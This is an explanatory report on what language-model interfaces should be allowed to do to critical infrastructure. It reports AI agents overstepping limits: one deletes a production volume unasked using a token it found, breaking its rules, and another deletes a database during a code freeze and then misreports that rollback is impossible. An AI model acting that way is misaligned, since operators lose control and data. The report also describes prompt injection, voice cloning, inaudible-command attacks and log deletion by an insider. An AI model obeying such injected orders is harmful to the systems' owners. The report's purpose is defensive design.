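# Which operations language-model interfaces should be permitted to perform on critical infrastructure

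## What happens when a language model administers infrastructure?

A language-model interface to infrastructure lets a person type or speak to a language model, which turns their words into calls to administrative tools. Instead of writing a command or clicking through a console, an administrator types "restart machine 14". The model converts the sentence into a structured request, called a tool call, and other software carries it out. Many tool calls only look something up, but others are privileged operations, which ordinary users may not perform because they can change, expose or stop systems that other people depend on. Any organisation that installs such an interface must decide which of these operations to allow, on which machines and with whose consent.

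Governments use "critical infrastructure" to mean essential services such as electricity, water and hospitals, whose failure harms the public, while computer administrators use it to mean the systems on which everything else in an organisation runs. The two meanings overlap when an essential service depends on ordinary computing. For example, if a water company runs its control-room software on the same machines as its payroll, a mistake in the payroll system can affect the pumps. Four systems of the second kind need a short introduction, because control of any one of them can bring control of much else.

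A hypervisor is software that runs many virtual machines on one physical computer and keeps them separate. Each virtual machine behaves like its own computer, so one physical computer may host an organisation's mail, database and staff accounts. Whoever controls the hypervisor can stop, copy or delete all the virtual machines without logging in to any of them.

A firewall passes or drops network traffic according to a list of rules. Rules that are too loose let intruders in, while rules that are too strict cut off legitimate users, sometimes including the administrators who would have to fix them.

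A key store holds the cryptographic keys, passwords and certificates that programs use to prove their identity and protect data, and it releases them only to those with permission. Someone who reads a key can impersonate its owner or decrypt the data it protects, and deleting the only copy can make that data permanently unreadable.

A system log records what software did, when, and on whose behalf, and investigators depend on it after a fault or a break-in. Programs often log more than they should. A secret-bearing log contains, or may contain, passwords, tokens, keys or personal data, and anyone who can read it may be able to get into the systems it describes.

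All four have a large blast radius, meaning that one wrong operation can affect many systems and people.

### From a sentence to a changed rule

Suppose an administrator sees an alert about a suspicious machine and says, "Block that address on the edge firewall", meaning the firewall between the organisation's network and the internet. A speech recogniser first converts the sound into the most probable words. If it passes on only one transcript, a misheard digit looks as certain as a correct one. Typing the request removes only the speech-recognition step.

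The application around the model then assembles a text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new sentence. The model generates either a reply or a tool call from this text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop. For the firewall request, the model's first call might fetch a list of firewalls. The application adds the list to the text, and the model uses the longer text to generate a second call that adds a rule. By then the model has supplied everything the administrator's sentence left out, including the address.

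A short request can omit details needed to write a firewall rule. In the worked example in Cisco's *Automate policy rule creation*, a guide to the assistant in the company's firewall manager, an administrator asks for a rule that lets one employee use Facebook at work only from the office. The assistant asks whether "Facebook" means an application, a web address or a network zone, and which policy the rule belongs to. It suggests a name for the rule and has the administrator pick the user and a category, then shows a summary and waits for confirmation. The word "block" is also ambiguous in this product, because Cisco lists both a plain block and a block with a reset as rule actions.

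Once the model has produced the tool call, ordinary software handles it. Many current products follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing tools to models and carrying the calls. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server*, written for a widely used key store, describes the parts of such a system. The host is the application in which the person converses with the model. A client connects the host to a server, which offers a list of tools, each a function with defined inputs and outputs. For the firewall request, the server turns the tool call into a request to the firewall's management software and attaches a credential, such as a token or a key. The management software checks the credential and whether its holder may add rules, then adds the rule. The rule may not take effect immediately. On firewalls from Palo Alto Networks, for example, a change first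 enters a draft configuration and does not affect traffic until someone commits the draft.

The system establishes meaning, identity and authority at different points on this path. The model determines the meaning, using the recogniser's output and the answers to any clarifying questions. If the model gets it wrong, no later step can correct the error, because the firewall receives a well-formed request to block one address and has no record that the administrator meant another.

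The firewall identifies users only by the credential they logged in with, so it cannot distinguish the administrator from a stranger at an unlocked keyboard.

What a language model can do to infrastructure depends on the permissions attached to the credential it uses. Nutanix, which sells a platform for running virtual machines, describes its MCP server as a "streamlined passthrough" and leaves all enforcement to the gateway behind it. This is sound engineering, but such a gateway can only check whether an account may perform an operation, not whether anyone asked for it.

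Makers also differ over whose credentials the assistant should use. According to Microsoft's *Managing access to Copilot in Azure*, the assistant for the company's cloud platform can do only what its user is permitted to do, so it inherits any excessive permissions along with the user's limits. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, points out that a user with overly broad access can now disrupt operations more easily, and that a user with narrow access may get a misleading answer, for instance about spending across all machines when only some are visible to that user. HashiCorp instead advises creating a separate token for the assistant with its own narrow permissions. This token can grant less access than the user has, but it can also grant more if the wrong person gets hold of it.

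### Four permission levels

The same model can explain a firewall's rules, propose a new rule, or apply it. Each operation requires its own decision about what the model may do, and there are four options.

| Permission level | What the interface may do | "Block that address" at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Retrieve and explain the state of a system | The model reports whether an existing rule already blocks the address |
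| Propose | Draft an exact operation for a person to approve | The model drafts the rule, and an administrator accepts or rejects it |
| Execute within fixed limits | Carry out the operation unasked, inside limits that other software enforces | The interface adds the rule, but only for a single outside address and only for an hour |
| Closed | Nothing; it has neither a tool nor a credential for the operation | An administrator adds the rule by another route |

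A home-lab write-up, *Giving an LLM the keys to my Proxmox cluster (carefully)*, describes the first two levels in use on four machines running a hypervisor platform. Its author lets the model freely check the cluster's health, storage and network layout, reasoning that the worst outcome is a wrong answer. The model can only propose changes to the cluster, which a person must approve before they are made. The reasoning about checks holds for storage figures but not for a key store, where a correct answer may reveal a password.

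*Token-efficient MCP server for Palo Alto Networks PAN-OS firewalls and Panorama*, a community project, is an example of the closed level. It sorts its tools into tiers and starts in the read tier. The server does not register any tool above the active tier, so the model never receives the tool's description and cannot call it. The number of tools in a tier is a poor measure of its danger. The "full" tier has 130 tools and can rewrite every security rule in the draft configuration, while the "admin" tier adds only seven, including the commit that makes a draft live and a raw command function.

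Limiting a model to proposing operations offers little protection if the model's own side of the system can also approve them. Something outside the model has to be able to block execution. This can be a policy gate, which is ordinary software that allows, refuses or refers each proposed operation under fixed rules, or an attended channel, which is a separate route for confirmation that the model can neither write to nor imitate.

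### Least privilege, the confused deputy and prompt injection

The oldest rule for granting such permissions is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer formulated in 1974. It says that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. HashiCorp's tutorial *Connect AI agents to Vault using the MCP server* applies this rule. The sample token lasts eight hours, and a script revokes it when the session ends. A wildcard in the token's permissions gives access to every secret in one section of the store, and HashiCorp tells readers to narrow this in production to a single application's secrets. A separate, more powerful token should be used to create new sections, so that the assistant never has permission to do so.

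Least privilege is hard to apply to a conversation. Traditional programs do a fixed set of things, so a developer can list the necessary permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to comment on one numbered item in a software project. The assistant needs write access to one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same item, it needs read access and no longer needs write access. Recomputing the permissions from scratch is secure but discards the conversation. Keeping the conversation means working out new permissions from text that may already contain material from strangers. Administrators usually avoid the problem by granting permissions broad enough for the whole session, which violates least privilege.

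Excess permission becomes dangerous when someone else can direct its use. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells "a nearly true story" about a compiler on a commercial computing service. Customers could name a file in which the compiler would write debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. One customer named the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records, which the customer had no right to touch. No line of the program was plainly wrong, but nothing linked the file name, which came from the customer, to the permission, which came from the compiler. A confused deputy is any program that someone leads, in this way, to use its authority for a person who lacks it.

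A language-model interface with its own credential is open to the same misuse. HashiCorp's tutorial warns that an MCP server listening on all network connections exposes the assistant's token for the key store to anyone who can reach the machine. That person needs no password for the key store because the server already holds the token.

A language model can become a confused deputy in a way that Hardy's compiler could not, through prompt injection. Someone plants text or sound in material the model processes, and the model follows it as an instruction. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) explains that a model works by repeatedly adding a fitting continuation to a single document. That document contains the administrator's request and everything the tools return, such as a log entry or the text of a support ticket. An order written in the ticket therefore appears in the same document as the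 administrator's. The application can label the ticket as information only, and the model will often treat it that way, but this is not guaranteed.

Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the same fix does not work for language models. A programmer can send commands and data to a database separately, and the database engine will never run the data. A language model does not separate the two. It predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text before it. Developers can train a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan for suspicious phrases. David C argues that these methods lower the odds of an attack but cannot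 rule it out, because the underlying technology does not distinguish instructions from data.

HashiCorp's security model instead attributes prompt injection to improper validation or sanitisation of user input, which is close to the comparison with database injection that David C warns against. His account better fits how language models work. A filter can remove a forbidden character from a form, but an order can be phrased in endless ways, and the harmful text need not come from the user.

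Banning outside instructions would not work either. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a model has to take some direction from what it reads, because even a tool's description is outside text that changes the model's behaviour. A useful change of course differs from an attack in the source of the new instruction and how far it alters the task, and current systems are poor at establishing the source. The same paper considers a model used as a guard that correctly refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests. An attacker can look for a request that falls in the remaining one per cent and use it every time.

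David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer could repair Hardy's compiler by making each file name carry its own permission. David C sees no equivalent repair for a model, only ways to make such confusion less likely and less damaging. He advises designers to assume that an attacker who can put text in front of the model may be able to do anything its tools can do, and adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. This is the basic case for the closed level and for privilege separation, which keeps dangerous permissions away from the part of a system that handles untrusted text.

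### Interfaces in use in 2026

Vendors have not agreed on safe default settings. Nutanix released version 0.8 of its MCP server in August 2026. According to NAND Research's *Nutanix MCP Server*, it exposes more than 1,000 operations of the company's platform, along with the permissions each one requires. Nutanix's own examples are modest, such as listing virtual machines and retrieving performance statistics. Virtualization Review's *Nutanix Launches MCP Server for AI Driven Cloud Operations* (2026) reports that the server is read-only by default, blocking everything except GET requests, which fetch information, until an administrator turns on write access. After that, the connected account's permissions determine which operations it can perform.

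HashiCorp chose the opposite default for Vault, although a key store is arguably the more delicate system. Write operations are on unless the administrator switches them off. HashiCorp's *MCP server tools* lists 16 tools, including ones that read, create and delete secrets, issue certificates, and remove a whole section of the store. Switching off write operations does not make the interface harmless, because the tool for reading a secret still works and returns the secret's value. HashiCorp acknowledges in its tutorial that secret values may reach the model, and tells users to enter passwords through the command line, never in the chat. It recommends the assistant for tasks that don't involve the values themselves, such as planning where to store secrets or checking that one exists under the right name.

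Cisco has two assistants with different safeguards. In the firewall manager, the assistant creates a rule in the chosen policy once the administrator confirms the summary. Its information on policies and configuration is updated only every 24 hours, so its answers about current rules can be a day out of date. In Secure Access, a separate Cisco product that controls how staff reach applications, an administrator must also approve each rule, but the new rule is disabled by default, according to Cisco's *Safeguards*. This gives an administrator who approves a mistaken summary a chance to notice before the rule affects anyone.

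Several of these products are not yet meant for production use. Nutanix calls its server a technical preview and does not support it in production. Red Hat gives the same status to a server that lets assistants create and manage virtual machines, and VMware gives it to a troubleshooting assistant for its own platform. HashiCorp's undated documentation page, *Vault MCP server*, labels the server a beta feature and strongly discourages using it in production. Cisco says its firewall assistant is available for early customer evaluation.

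## How do these interfaces go wrong when nobody is attacking?

A language-model interface can do serious damage while carrying out a genuine request from an authorised person. An ambiguous command fits more than one operation, target or scope, and the model may produce a tool call for the wrong one. Researchers usually call this ambiguity underspecification. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and the available context together do not determine a single sequence of actions. By that definition, "restart the mail server" is underspecified if the company has two mail servers but not if it has one, so a rule that looks only at wording cannot determine whether a request is underspecified.

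Administrators leave out six kinds of detail.

| What is unclear | Request | Some possible meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "Delete the old server" | The one with the oldest software, or the one the team replaced last week |
| Scope | "Clean up the snapshots" | Delete the expired ones, or delete them all |
| Environment | "Reset the database" | The test copy, or the live one |
| Quantity | "Give that machine another eight" | Eight gigabytes of memory, or eight processors |
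| Duration | "Open the port for the contractor" | For an hour, until the contract ends, or for good |
| Unsaid condition | "Reboot the mail servers" | All at once, or one at a time after tonight's backup |

Operators usually notice a wrong target quickly because something stops working, but they may take longer to notice a wrong duration. The contractor's port works as intended on the first day, and the harm comes months later if an intruder finds it still open.

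Environments are easy to confuse because many organisations keep several near-identical copies of a system. "Production" is the copy customers use, and "staging" is a copy where engineers try out changes before making them in production. Their names and addresses may differ by only a few characters.

Conditions that a request leaves unstated are harder to catch, because the request sounds complete. A colleague in the same office knows not to reboot the mail servers during the backup, but the model has that information only if someone wrote it down and the application included it in the model's input.

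### Three readings of "shut down the test host"

Administrators use "host" for any computer on a network, and also for the physical computer that runs a hypervisor. If a company has both a virtual machine for testing and a physical server on which the test machines run, an administrator who types "shut down the test host" could mean either one.

On the first reading, the interface stops the one virtual machine. Testing pauses, and someone can start the machine again in a few minutes.

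On the second reading, it stops the physical server and every virtual machine on it. If a colleague moved the payroll database there last month because the production servers were full, payroll stops too. The server is still labelled "test", which was accurate when someone chose the label, so a rule that protects only machines labelled "production" would allow the shutdown.

In the third reading, "shut down" means "retire", as in shutting down a project. The interface stops the virtual machine, deletes its disks and releases its address. The machine cannot then be restarted, and recovery depends on a backup stored elsewhere.

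### Do agents notice that a detail is missing?

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this with coding agents, programs that let a language model write software and run commands. They built 69 tasks from documented incidents and tool behaviour, such as restarting a test deployment, rolling back a release or silencing a known alert. They wrote 32 versions of each request, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether the operation affected a contained system or a shared one. The simulated system and the correct action stayed the same, so differences in behaviour came from the wording. Ordinary software compared the system before and after each run. The agents ran commands without asking anyone to confirm them.

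Across five combinations of model and agent program, the agents changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of all runs. Among only the runs in which the agent acted, the range was 55.8 to 67.8 per cent. The paper's abstract gives this higher range, and the next table also covers only those runs.

| What the wording varied | Safe result, clearest to vaguest | Wrong target, clearest to vaguest |
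|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9% to 8.6% | 9.6% to 75.1% |
| Intended action | 50.9% to 29.4% | 31.9% to 50.4% |
| Blast radius (contained to shared) | 42.4% to 43.0% | 37.3% to 37.6% |

Requests with vague targets did by far the most harm. When a request said something like "the old one", agents picked a plausible candidate from what they found nearby and went ahead. They often recovered from a loosely worded action if the request named one unique object.

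The bottom row is the most worrying for infrastructure. Agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs on contained systems and 64.0 per cent on shared ones, so the risk of wider damage made almost no difference to whether they acted. An organisation can't count on an agent to be more careful with a production firewall than with a scratch folder.

Agents exceeded the intended scope in 14.4 to 37.6 per cent of runs when the task was to change a single bounded object, such as a file or a software branch. The rate was 59.8 per cent for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2 per cent for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Ji and colleagues explain that a change to shared routing or alerting rules affects more than the item named in the request. The same is true of changes to firewalls and hypervisors. The infrastructure figure is based on few tasks, and Ji and colleagues treat it as a trend rather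 than a precise estimate.

Whether an agent asked a question depended mostly on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3 per cent of runs in one agent program and 44.5 per cent in another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 per cent. The program also mattered, as Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in its maker's program and 10.5 per cent in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the maker's program gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user.

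Agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, probably because they could list the possible targets. As the intended action became vaguer, they asked more often at first, but less often once it was very vague.

As stated in the paper, these rates do not predict accidents in a system where a person approves each command. Two of the three models are small and cheap, and stronger models may do better. The benchmark also leaves out ambiguity about time, so there is no comparable figure for the contractor's port.

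### What speech adds

Speech recognition can turn a clear request into an ambiguous or wrong one before the model receives it. The usual measure of a recogniser, the share of words it gets wrong, is a poor guide to this risk because a missing "the" counts as much as a changed digit in an address.

*VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues at Besimple AI, 2026) instead tested whether speech-recognition systems recover exact values. Eighty-five people recorded 300 workplace passages in English containing 1,482 items such as commands, file paths and account numbers. The best of the 19 systems recovered 91.8 per cent of the items but lost at least one item in 31.3 per cent of the recordings. The system with the fewest word errors ranked twelfth at recovering items.

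Technical speech was the hardest. The median system recovered 52.0 per cent of commands and 54.9 per cent of file paths. On average, the systems recovered every item in only 27.3 per cent of technical recordings, against 81.1 per cent of recordings about healthcare administration. The speakers read carefully and pronounced the symbols, which few people do in conversation. On the other hand, a typical recording held about five items, so a short request such as "restart machine 14" has fewer chances to go wrong.

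One of the paper's examples is the option "--dry-run", which tells many programs to simulate a command without carrying it out. A speaker says "double dash dry dash run", and the speech recogniser writes "dry run". The benchmark counts this as a failure because the dashes are missing. A language model might restore them, but if it doesn't, the program may carry out the command.

*Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents complete tasks after speech recognition. It gave the same agent 60 command-line tasks as typed text and as synthetic speech passed through different recognisers. The agent completed 40.75 per cent of the tasks from typed text, 24.20 per cent from speech through the Parakeet recogniser, and 40.84 per cent from speech through Google's Gemini. In a second set of tasks, which used human recordings and a graphical desktop, one agent completed 61.8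 per cent from text and between 55.4 and 59.3 per cent from speech. The choice of recogniser can therefore matter more than whether the operator speaks or types, and an organisation would do well to test a recogniser on its own machine names.

Chiba and colleagues also had a second model repair technical terms in the transcripts. With Parakeet, this raised completion from 40.60 to 52.45 per cent on 15 tasks whose files supplied many relevant names, but made almost no difference across all 50 tasks in that comparison. In administration, repair can also replace an obviously garbled machine name with the valid name of a different machine, and nobody reading the transcript would notice.

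Lost punctuation also changes meaning. "Don't. Stop the backup" and "Don't stop the backup" contain the same words but give opposite instructions. "Restart web one two" could refer to machine 12 or to machines 1 and 2. Noise can also remove a word and leave a sentence that sounds complete. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) describes a test using the request "Please send a package to fifteen Oak Street", with "fifteen" marked for removal. In a request to a firewall, the missing word could be a port number.

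An open microphone also picks up talk meant for someone else. Two administrators discussing whether to restart a server may say the words that would restart it. *Everything Counts* (2025), a study of people conversing with voice agents, traces part of the problem to faulty detection of when someone is speaking and to oversensitive recognition. Some benchmarks test whether a voice agent ignores side conversations, but *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* notes that they score the tool call the agent proposes, not what happens when software executes it.

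Better microphones would solve only part of this. *τ-Voice* (2026) examined 48 cases in which voice agents failed a task only when testers added noise and other realistic conditions. Sixteen involved transcription errors, and another sixteen involved reasoning errors. People using a voice-only interface also can't reread a request before sending it, as they could if they typed it, so they must rely on what the system says back to check it.

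### What a clarifying question can and cannot fix

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to unclear requests into three groups: asking for clarification, stating an assumption and proceeding, and proceeding without any sign of having noticed the ambiguity. For a research report, stating an assumption is often acceptable because the reader can see it and ask for another version. It's much less useful when the agent states the assumption only after acting on it, for example after deleting a production database the user didn't mean.

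Telling a model to ask when unsure does not work very well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only such instructions either asked about every request or asked vague questions that did not address the missing information. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also describes models that fall back on generic, safe questions. Li and colleagues propose training the model with a reward for questions whose answers make the correct response more likely. Constant questions also interrupt users, and *LHAW* (2026) concludes that current agents cannot reliably ask only when the answer is worth the interruption.

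In the test-host example, asking "Are you sure?" wouldn't rule out any of the three readings. Asking "Which host?" might establish whether the administrator means the virtual machine or the physical server, but not whether "shut down" means stop or retire. A better question would name the machine, the exact operation and what else would stop: "Power off physical server 7, which runs nine virtual machines, including payroll?" Ordinary software can look up those facts and put them in the question, so the warning about payroll doesn't depend on the administrator's memory or the model's output.

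Asking the administrator first doesn't help if they are mistaken about the system or approve without reading. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission requests. Many of those requests were presumably fine, but people who approve nearly everything get little practice at refusing.

Speech makes checking harder because the system can also mishear the correction. In *τ-Elicitation* (2026), voice agents using GPT, Gemini and Grok models got 69, 65 and 42 per cent of details such as names and codes wrong at the first attempt. They often read a detail back or asked for a spelling, but only 27, 37 and 24 per cent of the errors they checked ended up correct. Often the agents repeated the error or invented a new value. The read-back may also be wrong, since *EVA-Bench* (2026) found that voice systems swapped or dropped characters when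 speaking codes aloud. In telephone conversations from *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), some systems failed to recover even when callers spelled out their names. For machine names and addresses, showing the text on a screen is safer than checking it again by speech.

A clarifying question also makes sense only if the agent is working on something a person asked for. In the best-known accident of 2026, the agent added the destructive step on its own.

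### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Most accounts of what happened on Friday 24 April 2026 rely on *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

According to Crane, the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as a coding agent, was doing routine work in the staging environment when it encountered a mismatch in login credentials. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage in Railway's system, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

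The agent needed a credential for the deletion, so it searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete storage. The agent then sent Railway one request naming the volume. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

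The volume held the production database. The backups that PocketOS could see were lost too, because Railway stored them on the same volume, according to Crane. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

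When he published the post, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it, in a message that the technology news site Tom's Hardware reproduced. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms that the customer got all its data back.

Railway's account differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, and that the one used here had access to the whole account. He concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. On the backups, he says Railway also keeps copies at another site for disaster recovery, and that the deletion made the customer's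 backups appear unavailable in the control panel.

Press accounts added further differences. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, says the agent was allowed production-level access, whereas Crane's post describes a staging task and a token that the agent found. Jacobs also treats three months of data as permanently lost, a claim that the later recovery made out of date.

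Crane also published the agent's explanation, which was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates such an explanation afterward, when asked, and the text may not match what produced the action.

On the known facts, the model wrongly treated deletion as a fix for a login problem and failed to establish which environment the volume served. Ji and colleagues cite the case as an example of an instruction failing to confine the agent to staging. More precise wording might have helped, but the agent already had rules against destructive commands, which Crane says it broke.

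Those errors mattered because a token for managing domains could delete a production database and the deletion took effect at once. Railway's control panel already gave users 48 hours to undo the same action, and the company has since extended that delay to requests sent by software. A person could make the same kind of mistake. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer reports deleting the wrong production volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident. An employee replied that deletion through that route was immediate and permanent.

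### Other accidents

Replit, a service that builds software from typed descriptions, had a similar accident in July 2025. The software writer Jack Vanlightly recounts that its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, after Lemkin had told it to change nothing. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. The agent was able to delete the database against his instruction only because it could still alter live data during the freeze.

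Another failure arose from an unstated expectation about the order of work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev, against Claude's advice, moved one website onto infrastructure that already served another. He used Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys whole sets of servers from a written description, but forgot to supply the file recording what already existed, so the agent created duplicates. Grigorev stopped it, had it identify the duplicates and then uploaded the missing file, expecting the agent to finish removing the duplicates before it used the file. Instead, the agent followed the file, which covered both websites, and issued a command to destroy everything listed.

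The command deleted two and a half years of records and the snapshots Grigorev was relying on as backups. Amazon's support team helped restore the data within about a day. The agent had chosen the wrong scope for the clean-up, and its credentials let it destroy both sites without review. Grigorev now reviews each plan and runs any destructive step himself.

The loss of a database in July 2026 shows that even a command that appears only to inspect something can be dangerous. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the loss to 28 July, and the accounts of it go back to a developer's post on Reddit. According to a Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database of a personal project, with permission to run commands and repair the database's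 structure.

The agent ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database for this, which it wipes before each run. The agent supplied the address of the production database as the shadow. Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from outdated instructions that left out two of the tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

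The model put one address in the wrong field, so the command had the wrong target. An administrator approving the command would have seen a request to compare two structures, and could have spotted the danger only by recognising the address. The error caused a loss because access to the live database was unrestricted. With a read-only credential, the comparison would have failed with an error message.

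Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, blames the tools. He writes for Prisma and is promoting a new version that has no shadow database, so he has an interest in this diagnosis, but it fits the facts of the case. He also points out that when older tools refuse a destructive command, their error messages often name the option that overrides the refusal. An agent trying to complete its task may then add that option. Removing the destructive command from the tool prevents this, but Madden accepts that no tool can stop a program that holds the production credentials from opening its own connection to the database and running any command.

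## How can a false command reach the system?

A spoofed command appears to come from an authorised person but does not. A human administrator who receives an odd request can phone the supposed sender to check it, but a language-model interface has only the text or sound it receives and whatever the surrounding software can establish about where it came from.

| What is false | Example | Check that still passes |
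|---|---|---|
| The speaker | An intruder uses an administrator's stolen session or a copy of their voice | The session is valid, or the voice matches |
| The sound | A microphone picks up a command that nobody in the room can hear | The recogniser receives clear speech |
| The authority | An employee asks for something that only other staff may do | The employee's identity is real, and the interface's credential permits the operation |
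| The source | A support ticket contains an order, and the model follows it | A real administrator is logged in |

In the third row, as in spoofing, the firewall or hypervisor receives a valid call for an operation that no authorized person requested. This case isn't strictly spoofing, though, because nobody forges an identity.

### Stolen sessions and copied voices

The simplest way to pass for an administrator is to take over a session the administrator has already logged in to. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) lists session hijacking among the old web weaknesses that return when developers build language models into web applications. An intruder who hijacks a session on an ordinary console still has to learn how to use the console, but one who hijacks a session on a language-model interface can ask which machines matter most and have the model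 work out the commands.

Attackers can also target the interface's own credential. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is joint guidance from May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It warns that attackers can steal an agent's keys or tokens if an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or protects them poorly. The thief then acts under a trusted name, so the audit record looks normal and software that monitors for unusual behaviour may raise no alarm.

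If a system accepts spoken commands, an attacker can imitate an administrator by replaying a recording or using software that copies a voice from a sample. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid report that listeners judged a copied voice and its original to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and identified a copied voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time.

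Speaker verification software scores how closely a voice matches a stored sample. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner attacked several such systems in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023). Against Amazon's call-centre product, they succeeded about 10 per cent of the time with a single four-second attack and over 40 per cent within thirty seconds. Against weaker systems, they reached 99 per cent within six attempts. Voice copying and detection have both changed since 2023, so these figures don't measure today's products, but they suggest that a voice check should allow very few attempts and should never be the only check on a privileged operation.

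Criminals have exploited trust in a voice without any special software. *From Help Desk to Hypervisor* (Google Threat Intelligence, 2025) describes a group that phoned company help desks, posed as employees and talked the staff into resetting passwords. The callers used the first account to find out who administered the company's virtual machines. They then called again, posing as that administrator, and went on to take control of the hypervisors. The 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts reportedly also began with a call to a help desk. The criminals claimed to have encrypted more than 100 hypervisors, and MGM put the cost at about $100 million.

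In these cases the help-desk worker had the authority to reset a password and the caller had a plausible story, so the worker became a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler. If a hypervisor took spoken orders, criminals could skip the help desk and request the operation directly in a convincing voice. A help-desk worker can at least hang up and call back on a number the help desk already has.

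### Commands that people cannot hear

Microphones can pick up commands that people nearby cannot hear. In *DolphinAttack* (2017), researchers at Zhejiang University sent spoken commands to phones and smart speakers at frequencies above human hearing. The microphones turned the signal back into ordinary speech, and assistants including Siri and Alexa acted on it. *Light Commands* (2019), by researchers in Japan and the United States, showed that a laser could also deliver commands, at distances of up to 110 metres and through a closed window. The light made the microphone respond as if it had received sound. Many of the devices did not properly check who was speaking, so the team could use them to open a smart lock on a front door.

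Earlier voice assistants first turned speech into text. Some newer models take in sound directly, so there may be no transcript for other software or an administrator to check. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), Sadasivan and colleagues created background noise that made such a model respond as though someone had given it a particular command. The noise also worked when they played it through the air.

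These attacks work only if the attacker can get sound or light to the right microphone. That is difficult in a locked control room but easier when an administrator's phone is in a café, or during a conference call. An organisation that doesn't need spoken commands can prevent all such attacks by leaving the microphone off.

### What a verified identity leaves open

Even perfect speaker verification would establish only who was speaking, not what they meant or whether they had the right to order it.

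The joint guidance describes a case in which a malicious insider misuses an agent without forging anything. An organisation uses the agent to install security patches and gives it broad permission to write across the file system. The insider asks it to apply a patch to all devices and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group.

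An identity check would not have stopped the deletion, because the insider really was an employee. The system checked the agent's permissions but not the employee's. An assistant limited to its user's permissions, as Microsoft's is in Azure, should have refused to delete the logs for a user without that right. Deleting logs also does more harm than deleting most other files, because an investigator would search them for signs of what else the insider had done.

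A request can be ambiguous even when it comes from someone with full authority. A firewall administrator who says "clean up the logs" may want to archive the old ones, compress them or remove duplicates. Even a perfect voice match would not show which of these the administrator wants.

The timing of permission checks also matters. ASD's ACSC warns against systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up and rely on the result for every later call. In another of its scenarios, an attacker compromises a scheduling tool connected to a customer-support agent. The agent keeps using its stored approvals, so the attacker reaches account functions that should have required a fresh check for each request.

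An honest administrator can also pass on a false command. Defences that label text by its origin generally trust whatever the user types, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) points out. The paper credits the programmer Simon Willison with the objection that someone can trick a user into pasting hostile text. If an administrator copies an error message from a public forum into the conversation, such a defence treats the stranger's words as the administrator's own.

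### Orders planted in working material

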